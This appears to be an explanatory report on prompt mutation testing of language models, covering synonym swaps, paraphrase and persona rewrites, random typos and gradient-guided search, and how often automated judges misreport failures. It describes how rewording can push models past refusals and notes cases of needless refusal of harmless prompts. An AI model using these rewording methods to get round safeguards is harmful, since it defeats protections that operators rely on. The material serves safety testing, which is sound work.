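# Adversarial prompt mutation: semantic substitution, random perturbation and gradient-guided search in testing generative models

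## What is a prompt mutation test?

Prompt mutation is a method for testing generative models, which produce text, images or video from a written request. The tester alters a prompt that has a known correct response and checks whether the model fails on the altered version. The original is called the seed prompt, the rule for altering it a mutation operator, and the result a mutant. Testers use the method because a model may handle one phrasing of a request correctly but mishandle another, which a fixed list of test prompts cannot reveal. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of 97 harmful requests in their original wording, but altered versions of the same requests produced 19 failures that human reviewers confirmed.

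Mutation operators fall into three main families. Semantic substitution changes the wording of a prompt while trying to keep what it asks for. Random perturbation randomly changes characters, tokens or the numbers that represent them. Gradient-guided search uses the model's gradients to calculate which change should move the model closer to a failure.

This report uses one harmless example throughout. Suppose a company instructs its assistant to answer only cooking questions. The seed prompt is "How do I fix a bicycle puncture?" The assistant should decline, so if it explains how to patch the tube, the test has found a failure.

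Assistants of this kind exist, and they fail in this way. The research prompt for a cooking assistant in *PVDetector* (2026) even supplies a stock refusal for requests such as a poem about the moon. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, set up 21 single-purpose assistants on each of 20 models with downloadable weights and asked them off-topic factual questions. When the questions came plainly, in English, the model Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99.32% of them. A second language model then reworded the questions to look on-topic while keeping their content, and Qwen-3's refusals fell to 28.70%. For Llama-3.3 (70B) the rate went from 69.73% to 4.21%. Averaged over these two and Gemma-3 (27B), the share of off-topic questions that got through rose from about 12% to about 83%. (The paper's introduction gives 70.72% for the second figure, but the per-model results show that 70.72 is the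 rise in percentage points.)

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Puncture" might be one token or two, depending on the model. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it. Tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. The model then does arithmetic on these lists to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It uses these probabilities to select the tokens of its reply one at a time.

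Because the process is arithmetic, a tester can measure how close the model is to failing. For the cooking assistant, one possible measure is the probability that the reply begins "First, remove the wheel". A measure that rises as the output gets closer to the failure is called a risk score. Many methods instead use a loss, which falls as the output gets closer to a chosen target. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability, which is about 4.6 when the probability is 1% and about 0.7 when it is 50%.

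The gradient of such a score is the list of its derivatives, one for each number in the input, and each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes. If an embedding had only two numbers and the gradient of the risk score were (3, −1), raising the first number by 0.1 would raise the score by about 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 would lower it by about 0.1. In general, if s is the score, e the embedding, g the gradient and d a small change, then s(e + d) ≈ s(e) + g · d. The approximation holds only near the starting point, which matters a good deal for text.

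Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. A tester who can read the weights and gradients has white-box access, while one who can only send prompts and see outputs has black-box access, the usual position of anyone outside the company that runs a commercial model. Some black-box interfaces also return the model's probabilities. The 2018 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* describes methods that use these probabilities to pick the words most worth changing.

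### The test loop

The tester first runs the seed unaltered. If the assistant explains puncture repair to a user who asks plainly, it has already failed, and no mutation caused the failure. Moshood and colleagues drew their 97 seeds from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 requests for testing whether models refuse unsafe tasks. They looked only for cases in which a model refused the seed and then complied with a mutant.

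Next the tester applies a mutation operator. Semantic substitution might turn the seed into "What's the best way to mend a flat bike tyre?" Random perturbation might produce "How do I fix a bicylce punctrue?" by swapping two randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring letters. Gradient-guided search might add words that the gradient ranks as likely to raise the risk score, as in "How do I fix a bicycle puncture? whisk gently tray". All three examples are invented, and the last is more readable than real outputs usually are. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that current optimization methods typically generate gibberish.

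Before running the mutant, the tester checks it. "How do I fix a curdled custard?" differs from the seed by two words, and the assistant ought to answer it, so an answer would be no failure at all. Moshood and colleagues automated this step with four filters:

- A grammar classifier rejects a mutant that scores below 0.5 for acceptability.
- A small language model, GPT-2, measures perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. The filter rejects a mutant with more than twice the perplexity of its seed.
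- An embedding model compares the meaning of mutant and seed, and the filter rejects a similarity below 0.80. (The team waived this for the operator that swaps one social group for another, since that swap changes the embedding by design.)
- A character-by-character comparison rejects near-duplicates, those more than 0.95 similar to the seed or to the prompt they came from.

Filters like these affect what a test can find. The first two would probably reject the misspelt puncture question, so a tester interested in typing errors has to loosen them. Lei and colleagues used a language model to compare the content of each reworded question with the original, and it found a match in about 98.6% of cases.

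The tester then sends the mutant to the model, and a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the output counts as a failure. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, describe the usual automated judges: keyword matching, classifiers trained on labelled text, and language models given the exchange and instructions for assessing it. A keyword judge for the cooking assistant could search for the stock refusal and record a failure whenever it is missing. This check is easy to run, but it would count the refusal "Sorry, bicycles are outside my area" as a failure. Language models handle such variation better but make other mistakes. Rando and colleagues warn that they fall short of human judgment, and that many implementations count any reply short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is harmless.

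Moshood and colleagues ran 1,836 mutants on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and had three automated judges vote on each reply. The majority vote flagged 312 cases in which a model had apparently refused the seed and complied with the mutant. Three researchers then read every flagged case to check whether the mutant kept the intent of its seed and whether the reply did what the mutant asked. A case that meets both conditions is a validated failure, and only 19 (6.1%) did. Another study could find a very different rate, because this one depends on the judges, the mutants and the two models, which refuse most things. Still, a count of failures from automated judges alone could be too high by a factor of about sixteen, as it was here.

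Last, the tester keeps the mutant or discards it. A mutant that is kept can be mutated again, so changes accumulate over several rounds. Moshood and colleagues kept every mutant that passed the filters and chose the next prompt and operator at random. They did not use the model's replies to guide these choices, because they wanted to test whether its behaviour stays consistent across phrasings rather than search for phrasings that make it fail.

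Other systems use the verdict to guide the next mutation. Purpura and colleagues outline a common design in which one language model writes a prompt, a second assesses the target's reply, and the first revises the prompt based on that assessment. *AdversaBench* (2026) has a simple version with five operators. Four times in five, the system reuses the operator that has worked best so far on that category of seed; otherwise it picks one at random. It stops after five attempts on a seed.

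### Where the idea came from

The loop comes from software testing. In the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to the commands. These characters crashed programs that should have been able to handle them. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, followed this up with a program called fuzz, which generated streams of random characters. They fed its output to 88 standard programs across seven versions of UNIX. On each version they tested in full, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung.

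Fuzz testing, as the technique became known, showed that an automated stream of senseless input could find real faults with little effort. Its results are also easier to judge than those of prompt testing. As UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* explains, a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise, even if its response isn't sensible. A computer can apply that rule without help. A language model that explains puncture repair against its instructions has not crashed, so a person or another program has to read the reply to notice the fault. The original fuzz program also generated its input from scratch. Later tools such as American Fuzzy Lop, released in 2013, alter existing inputs and keep the ones that reach new parts of the program, which is much closer to working from seed prompts.

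A prompt mutation test changes only the request and keeps the system fixed. The word "mutant" can mislead because it has an older use in software testing. In classic mutation testing, programmers plant small faults in a program to find out whether their tests catch them. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies that idea to AI agents by altering the agent's own instructions, on the principle that a good agent should tolerate a synonym but react when an instruction disappears.

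Gradient-guided search has a separate origin in research on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. The changes were almost invisible, and they called the altered images "adversarial examples". Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left handwritten digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly, while optimized changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought its accuracy to zero. Many of the same images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, an early hint that a tester without access to one model might search for adversarial examples on another.

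Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. Their method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image, J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. With ε at 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the step made a simple digit classifier misclassify 99.9% of images.

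The same paper explains why random noise has so much less effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of size m and adds up the results. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total shifts by εmn. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, so the expected shift is zero and its typical size is only εm√n. For a digit image of 784 pixels, a change that follows the gradient is therefore 28 times as effective as a typical random one of the same size. Real networks are not this simple, but this is the basic reason to expect guided search to work better than random perturbation.

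### Why text is harder than pixels

The small step and the measure of its size are both hard to carry over to prompts. A pixel's value can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no word one hundredth of the way from "fix" to "mend". A tester can still compute a gradient on the embeddings and use it to move them, but as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), the changed embeddings may not match any word. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* describes one workaround, which is to use the nearest real word. That word may be much further from the original than the small step for which the gradient was accurate, so using it may leave the risk score unchanged or even lower it.

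The other difficulty is defining a small change. Image researchers could agree on a limit, such as moving no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range, and be confident that a picture of a cat would still show a cat. Text has no such limit. Editing one or two words can significantly change what a sentence means, according to *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018). Changing even one character can be too much. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites work on image generators in which such a change turned one word into another, and the generator drew a different object. If "boat" becomes "goat", a picture of a goat is the correct output and doesn't reveal a fault in the generator.

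Rando and colleagues add that limiting the change would mean little anyway for the most-studied failures. A model should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt, so a mutant can expose that failure however much it differs from its seed. The cooking assistant is closer to the image case, because whether an answer is wrong depends on what the mutant asks. This example is therefore stricter than many published tests, because every mutant has to remain a question about punctures.

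The families deal with these difficulties differently, and they also differ in what they require of the tester.

| Family | Access it needs | What it changes | Feedback from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic substitution | Black-box | Words, phrasing or sentence structure, with the request meant to stay the same | Optional: Moshood and colleagues use none, while *AdversaBench* favours operators that have already worked |
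| Random perturbation | Black-box for characters and tokens; white-box for embeddings | Characters, tokens or embeddings, drawn by chance | None |
| Gradient-guided search | White-box, to the tested model or to a stand-in whose mutants the tester then tries on it | Tokens or embeddings, chosen by the derivative of a risk score or loss | Yes, through the gradient |

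## How does semantic substitution work, and does the meaning survive?

Semantic substitution ranges from swapping one word to having a language model rewrite the whole request in another person's voice. Bigger changes cover more of the ways people phrase things, but they are also more likely to change what is being requested.

### From one word to a full rewrite

LEST (LLM Evaluation through Specification-driven Testing), which Moshood and colleagues built to test Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, has seven operators that cover most of this range. The smallest replaces a word with a near-synonym. A grammar program finds the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the prompt but skips names and negations, since changing those would probably change the request. The system then looks up each word's neighbours in a set of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms together and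 antonyms apart. It discards any neighbour that is a different part of speech and corrects the ending of the one it picks. "How do I fix a bicycle puncture?" might become "How do I repair a bicycle puncture?" Without the part-of-speech rule, the system could replace "fix" with "predicament", a synonym of the noun "fix".

Two more operators insert or delete an adjective or adverb, for example by adding "quickly" to "How do I fix a bicycle puncture?" This usually changes the request little, but deleting "vegan" from "How do I make a vegan custard?" changes the ingredients in the correct answer.

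Another pair changes the grammatical person. "How do I fix a bicycle puncture?" becomes "How does a person fix a bicycle puncture?", or the reverse. The two questions are equivalent for punctures, but some of the study's seeds concern self-harm, and there a model might have good reason to respond differently to someone asking about themselves.

The identity operator replaces one social group with another, using a handmade dictionary that covers gender, race or ethnicity, religion, nationality, age, disability, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. For example, "Can an old man fix a bicycle puncture?" might become "Can a young man fix a bicycle puncture?" The operator deliberately changes what the prompt refers to, and the tester assumes that the right response stays the same. That assumption needs checking each time, because a different response isn't always biased. A cooking assistant,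 for instance, should suggest different menus for a Muslim guest and a Hindu guest.

Paraphrase can change every word at once. LEST paraphrases with a small language model trained for the task. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, instead used machine translation to turn each seed into a language distant from English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back again. They preferred translation software because it never refuses. A safety-trained language model often refuses to rephrase a harmful request, or distorts it, so the mutants it produces are a biased sample.

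The largest rewrites give the request a speaker. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite seeds from the point of view of a persona, a short description of an imaginary person. Some personas were experts, such as a political strategist, with a stated motive and matching skills. Others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor, with an age, home city, religion and level of wealth. A tester can choose the persona or let a language model invent one for each seed. If the model invents one, it also scores from 0 to 1 how well the new and current personas suit the seed, and the system keeps the new one unless it scores lower. With a baker as the persona, the puncture question might become "I deliver my cakes by bike and the front tyre has just gone flat. How do I patch it before the icing melts?"

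Without personas, an average of 15.3% of mutants drew an unsafe reply across six models, as judged by GPT-4o. One fixed expert persona raised this to 25.7%, and expert personas invented for each seed raised it to 22.3%. The two fixed ordinary-user personas lowered it slightly, to 14.3% and 13.3%. Invented ordinary-user personas reached 16.0% and produced the most varied wording of any condition. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, tested only GPT-4o and found that every persona added to the existing system raised the rate. The benefit of ordinary-user personas therefore seems to depend on the model.

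These figures count unsafe replies, and Deng and colleagues describe no check that a mutant is still the same request as its seed. In one of their examples, the seed is a request for an argument for a discriminatory claim, while the mutant is a question about which studies a political campaign could interpret selectively to support it. That change is acceptable if a tester wants to find harmful output by any route, but not if the tester wants to know whether wording alone affects the model. The personas also only roughly reflect how real users write. One of 11 industry practitioners who tried the tool remarked that most of its prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group.

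*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) measures the effect of writing style more carefully. Its pipeline rewrites test questions both in the voice of a persona and in Standard American English, so it compares two rewritten texts. It then runs an entailment check to test whether the content of one text follows from the other.

### Consistency as a test

Comparing a seed with its mutant is a form of metamorphic testing, which is used when the tester doesn't know the correct output but does know how two outputs should relate. For example, someone who can't work out the square of 317.4 can still check that a program returns the same number for 317.4 and −317.4. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online edition of the 1998 report that introduced the method, proposes building new tests from ones a program has already passed, to look for errors the earlier tests missed.

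Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. A metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ is the original input, x₂ the altered one and f the system under test. If the relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the relation Rₒ should hold between the outputs. For the cooking assistant, Rᵢ could be "x₂ asks the same thing as x₁" and Rₒ "the assistant declines both or answers both". A test reports a fault when Rᵢ holds but Rₒ does not.

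Some tests expect the output to change. Adding a negation to a film review, for example, should change the sentiment that a model assigns to it. For identity swaps, testers usually expect the output to stay the same. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) defines a model P as fair if P(x) = P(f(x)), where f here stands for the replacement. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports that combining relations can reveal biased behaviour better than single changes, although some combinations diluted the stronger change and drew evasive answers.

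A model can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, an assistant that explains puncture repair to everyone satisfies the relation above perfectly. Cho and colleagues could measure how often consistency and correctness diverged because their test questions came with correct answers. In about 27% of their tests, the model got the original question wrong but the relation still held. In another 11%, the model got the original right but the relation failed, which usually suggests an error on the altered version. LEST avoids the first problem by counting only mutants whose seeds the model refused.

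Rᵢ is the harder problem. A program can change the sign of a number exactly, but whether two prompts ask the same thing is a judgment, so a program that tries to preserve the meaning will sometimes fail. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18% of tests broke the relation. They then read 967 of these cases and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad alteration of the input, such as a misspelling operator turning "capital" into "apitpul".

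Rerunning the test does not remove such errors. Across ten runs of each failed test, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad inputs failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. The flaw in a bad input is present on every run, while a real fault may appear only on some because the model's replies vary randomly.

For some tasks, a tester can guarantee the logical relation between the original prompt and the altered one. The *LGMT* (2026) framework does this for reasoning problems by deriving its changes from the rules of first-order logic. Its evaluation covered 3,091 groups of problems on six models, and an audit of sampled reports suggested that few were false. The method works because these problems already have a logical form. A request for a recipe or medical advice doesn't, so the tester has to estimate whether the meaning survived.

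### Why similarity scores miss changes of meaning

The usual estimate is a similarity score. An embedding model turns each text into a single list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Lists that point in the same direction score 1. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

Small edits can change a sentence's meaning and still pass a filter that sets a minimum similarity score. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists several that keep nearly all the words, such as swapping subject and object, attaching an adjective to a different noun, or adding a negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants scores 0.96 against a copy with the words "very well" added, and 0.98 when one of the two contains a negation. A filter would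 therefore rate the contradiction as the closer match. An entailment check suits this case better because entailment models have a separate category for contradiction.

Swapping words for synonyms can change a text's meaning, a problem researchers found well before they began testing chatbots. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs that swap synonyms in a text until a classifier changes its label, for example from a positive film review to a negative one. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the pass mark. The programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In one example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a classifier could correctly label negative.

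The team then tightened one of the programs by adding a grammar checker and using human ratings to set minimum similarities of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole passages. The average rating rose to about 4. The attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews, and by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets. Strict thresholds also reject some valid mutants, so some of the lost successes were valid. Still, the original 86.6% is hard to treat as a measure of how fragile the classifier was.

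Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often such tests raise false alarms. They generated 8,000 test cases with four word-level methods, of which 3,262 made a classifier appear to fail, and had people read 500 of those. In 44%, the correct answer had changed along with the text, so the classifier's new answer was not an error. For example, in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it was fully charged, one method had replaced "charged" with "indicted", which is a synonym only in the legal sense.

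Huang and colleagues also explain that the usual scores miss this because most words in the two texts are identical, so one changed word has little effect on a score for the whole text. Their method, AEON, compares short stretches of about five tokens around each change. The final similarity score gives a weight of 0.1 to the least similar stretch, 0.2 to the average stretch and 0.7 to the full text. Filtering with AEON, which also scores how natural a text sounds, reduced false alarms from 44% to 26%, so about one reported error in four was still invalid.

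Better software may not entirely solve the problem of preserving meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had people make the word substitutions. People fooled the classifier with far fewer attempts than the algorithms, but their texts were no more natural than the best algorithms' and preserved the sentiment no better. Part of the difficulty seems to be that few words have a substitute that fits the same sentence and means the same thing.

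### What LEST tested and how

LEST applies these methods to current models, with people checking the results. It starts from system cards, the documents companies publish with each major model to describe its capabilities, risks and test results. Moshood and colleagues wanted to know which safety claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 an outsider could check. Software extracted 178 candidate statements on mental health and self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and fairness. Three researchers read them all and identified 56 as safety claims.

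Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour, or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat. The team then searched SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests, for seed prompts and found at least one suitable prompt for 17 of the 29 claims. The reply to a seed prompt had to count as evidence about the claim itself, so a prompt on the same general topic was not enough.

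Refusal is also the wrong test for some claims. For example, one claim in the cards is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, and a model that complied would confirm it. The researchers judged that a switch from refusal to compliance would count against 11 of the testable claims, and their seeds covered nine of these.

The team made the mutants in five 20-minute runs of LEST, each starting from the same 97 seeds. The four filters described earlier applied throughout, and many of the mutants that passed had been through several operators.

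This produced far more prompts than the team wanted to pay to run. To choose among them, they raised the minimum cosine similarity from 0.80 to 0.85 and required each mutant to differ enough in vocabulary from its seed and from every mutant of that seed already chosen. They measured this difference by Jaccard distance, the fraction of the distinct words in two prompts that appear in only one of them. "How do I repair a bicycle puncture?" and the puncture seed share six of their eight distinct words, so the distance is 2/8, or 0.25. "How do I mend a bike puncture?" and the seed share five of nine, so the distance is 4/9, or about 0.44.

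A higher threshold for this distance ensures that mutants differ more from their seeds, but it leaves fewer mutants and covers fewer seeds. At 0.20, LEST kept 11,081 mutants from all 97 seeds. At 0.60, it kept 205 mutants from 48 seeds. The team chose 0.40, which left 1,849 mutants from 87 seeds, and a classifier then removed 13 that no longer looked harmful. At 0.40, the "repair" version above would fail and the "mend a bike" version would pass. The rule excludes the smallest edits to short prompts, which are the edits most likely to preserve the meaning.

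### The results by operator

The automated judges flagged 312 changes from refusal to compliance, 126 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 186 for GPT-5.5. The table divides these flags and the 19 validated failures by operator. "Mutants tried" includes only mutants whose seed the model had refused, and counts a mutant twice if it was eligible on both models. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Last operator applied | Mutants tried | Flagged by judges | Validated by people | Validated per 1,000 tried |
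|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1,143 | 95 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Synonym replacement | 965 | 50 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Identity swap | 591 | 100 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Modifier inserted | 446 | 32 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Modifier deleted | 226 | 33 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Change of person (both directions) | 46 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Identity swaps lose their apparent lead once the judges' flags are validated. They produced the most flags, from about half as many tries as paraphrase, but five of the six rows have between four and seven confirmed failures per 1,000 tries. Deletion has only one confirmed failure, so a second would double its rate.

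Moshood and colleagues decline to rank the operators, partly because 19 cases are too few. The operators also worked on different mixtures of topics, so a high count may reflect the topic. The table credits only the last operator in a chain, though an earlier one may have caused the failure. The data do support the weaker conclusion that confirmed failures came from five different operators and that a tester who used only one would have missed some.

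Results varied widely by topic. Requests about fairness and bias made up 22 of the 97 seeds but produced 209 of the 312 flags. Only five of those 209 survived validation, compared with 14 of the 103 flags on other topics. One likely reason is that fairness prompts had less protection against changes of meaning. The team had waived the similarity filter for identity swaps, and they did not use the harmfulness classifier on this topic because it had labelled some harmful fairness prompts harmless.

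The 19 failures came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and seed that the team could test, or 6.6%. They contradict six of the nine system-card claims that the seeds covered. The share of contradicted claims is much higher because one failure can count against several claims, and a single exception contradicts a claim that a model does not do something. In the paper's leading example, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one racial group but listed slurs against another, and it did so again in all four repeats. That contradicts its system card's claim that the model does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. However, besides changing the group, the mutant no longer mentioned that the speaker wanted to use the slurs, which some readers might consider a change of intent.

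### Why changed requests pile up among the failures

The filters did fairly well on the test set as a whole. The researchers read a sample of 150 mutants and found that 134 (89%) preserved the seed's harmful intent. But only 88 of the 312 flagged cases preserved it, while 159 did not, 47 were unclear, and the three readers could not agree on the other 18.

The gap is a selection effect. A model should answer a request that has lost its harmful intent, like the earlier question about curdled custard, but a judge that only checks for refusals would flag that answer. Mutants whose meaning has changed are therefore much more likely to look like failures.

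Bayes' rule gives an estimate of how much more likely. It compares the odds that a flagged mutant had changed its intent with the odds for mutants in general:

(159 / 88) ÷ (16 / 134) ≈ 15

If the sample of 150 is typical of everything the team ran, the judges flagged about 3% of the mutants that kept the original intent and about 44% of those that lost it.

The ratio of 15 is approximate because it leaves out the 65 cases that were unclear or disputed. Counting them all as preserved would lower it to about 9, and counting them all as changed would raise it to about 21. The ratio also depends on only 16 altered mutants in the sample, and it pools two models that may behave differently, with some mutants counted once for each model. But even a ratio of about 9 is large enough to make the 89% figure a poor guide to the quality of the reported failures.

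Harmless mutants account for a larger share of apparent failures when the model is safer. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 mutants, 100 of which have become harmless, and the model answers all 100. If it also fails on 90 of the other 900, the tester sees 190 apparent failures, of which 47% are real. If a better model, tested with the same operators and filters, fails on only nine of the 900, the tester sees 109, of which 8% are real. This may partly explain why only 6% of the flags for these two models were valid, compared with 56% for the weaker classifiers that Huang and colleagues tested in 2022.

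Besides lost intent, some false alarms arose because the judges mislabelled replies. The researchers read the replies in the 135 cases where the intent was preserved or unclear, and found real compliance in 19 and none in 94. The other 22 were unclear or disputed. Repeating the prompts would not have exposed the lost intent or the mislabelled replies. When the team sent every flagged mutant four more times, the judges labelled about 80% of the new replies as compliance, although people had rejected most of the original cases.

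The judges may also have missed real failures. People read only the cases that the judges had flagged, so any real failure that the judges misclassified as a refusal is missing from the 19.

### Judging the reply against the original request

Lost intent made much less difference in the study by Zhou and colleagues, who sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original, a back-translated paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. A language model rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures, but in only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had softened into abstract ones.

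Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests got a safe reply in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied unsafely to at least one form of 27.8% of requests. Excluding rewordings that had lost the original intent lowered this figure only to 25.9%, and did not change the figures for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

Differences in how the studies judged replies probably explain much of the contrast with LEST. Zhou and colleagues gave their judge the original harmful request and asked whether the reply offered useful help with it. A mutant that has become harmless gets a harmless reply, which doesn't count as a failure by that test. LEST's judges labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance, so a helpful answer to a harmless question counted as compliance. The equivalent of Zhou and colleagues' method for the cooking assistant would be to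 ask "Does this reply explain how to repair a puncture?" instead of "Did the assistant refuse?" The comparison between the studies is loose, since they used different models and operators, and Zhou and colleagues relied on the same judge for both intent and replies. But changing the question takes little effort, and it would have kept the reply about curdled custard from being counted as a failure.

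To check whether chance could explain their results, they also sent each original request five times to two of the models, with the randomness setting at its minimum. The wording of the replies often varied, but no request that had drawn a safe reply drew an unsafe one. The differences between forms therefore seem to come from the forms themselves.

No form was worse on every model. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original on a single model, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the rewording made unsafe replies less common. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose unsafe replies rose from 7.6% to 13.5% in Chinese. Trying several forms found more failures than any single form because different requests failed in different forms.

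Rewording also made the models refuse things they should have answered. Of 250 harmless prompts, between 6% and 18% were answered in their original form but refused in at least one reworded form. The harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some of what semantic substitution finds is general sensitivity to wording rather than a specific weakness in safety training. A tester who mutates only the puncture question would miss needless refusals, such as a cooking assistant turning down a recipe request because of how the user phrased it.

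## What do random changes to a prompt find?

Random perturbation does not need the dictionaries, paraphrasing models and similarity scores that semantic substitution uses. Its mutants take almost no computation to make, so a tester can run thousands of them, and much of what the method finds comes from the number of attempts rather than from any particular edit.

### Typos, capitals and stray characters

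Some character-level operators imitate typing errors, such as swapping neighbouring letters or hitting an adjacent key. Others change the case of random letters ("hOw do I fIx a bicycle puNcture?"), insert extra letters, or add invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. A person would read most of the resulting prompts as the original question, unless an edit happens to spell another word, like the earlier change from "boat" to "goat".

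Swapping two letters can affect a model more than a reader because the model processes text as tokens. "Bicycle" might be one token, while "bicylce" might split into three fragments whose embeddings have little to do with bicycles. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by keeping the text the same and choosing at random among the possible ways to split it into tokens. The accuracy of a small Llama model trained only on the standard splits fell by 29.8%. Training on random splits made models more robust to such changes.

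Token-level operators replace, delete or add whole tokens. The simplest appends a suffix of tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, ten-token suffixes, so random draws will find a failure only if a reasonable share of them cause one. Random suffixes are a fair test of whether irrelevant text distracts the model, but a poor way to find the rare suffix that a gradient-guided search looks for.

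Random edits can also push a model's output in a consistent direction. In the simple classifier described earlier, random changes mostly cancelled out because the classifier only multiplied and added. Language models also contain steps that do more than multiply and add. Suppose a unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the input is 0. Raising the input by 1 gives an output of 1, and lowering it by 1 gives 0. If both changes are equally likely, the average output rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the average change to the input is zero.

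Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, looked for such shifts in three models with downloadable weights. For each classification task, they altered each of 200 examples in 200 random ways, using typos, invisible characters, markup and changes of layout. The average output on the altered prompts often differed from the output on the clean prompt. The random changes improved accuracy on some tasks. On others, subtracting a constant from the model's scores recovered part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that many of the errors had a common cause. A tester who collects a hundred failures from random typos may therefore have found only one fault.

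### Why repeated tries find rare failures

If a model fails on each try with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that K tries all miss the failure is (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01, the chance of finding the failure is 1% in one try, 63% in 100 tries and 95% in 300 tries. If a tester runs 300 tries and sees no failure, the true rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, a cooking assistant that receives 10,000 off-topic questions a day would answer about 100 of them.

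Replies can differ between tries because the mutated prompts differ, or because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, so its replies to the same prompt are nearly identical.

The formula overstates the chance of success when tries aren't independent. If a model always gives the same reply to a given prompt, sending that prompt 100 times is no better than sending it once. Differences between seeds have a similar effect. Suppose half the seeds fail on 2% of tries and the other half never fail. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries per seed will find a failure for 87% of the first half and none of the second. That is 43% of all seeds, while the formula predicts 63%.

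How a tester divides the tries between new mutants and repeats therefore matters. Suppose 10% of random mutants of the puncture question make the assistant fail half the time, and the rest never do. Each of the following plans uses 20 tries:

| Plan | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 20 mutants, one reply each | 64% |
| 4 mutants, five replies each | 33% |
| 1 mutant, 20 replies | 10% |

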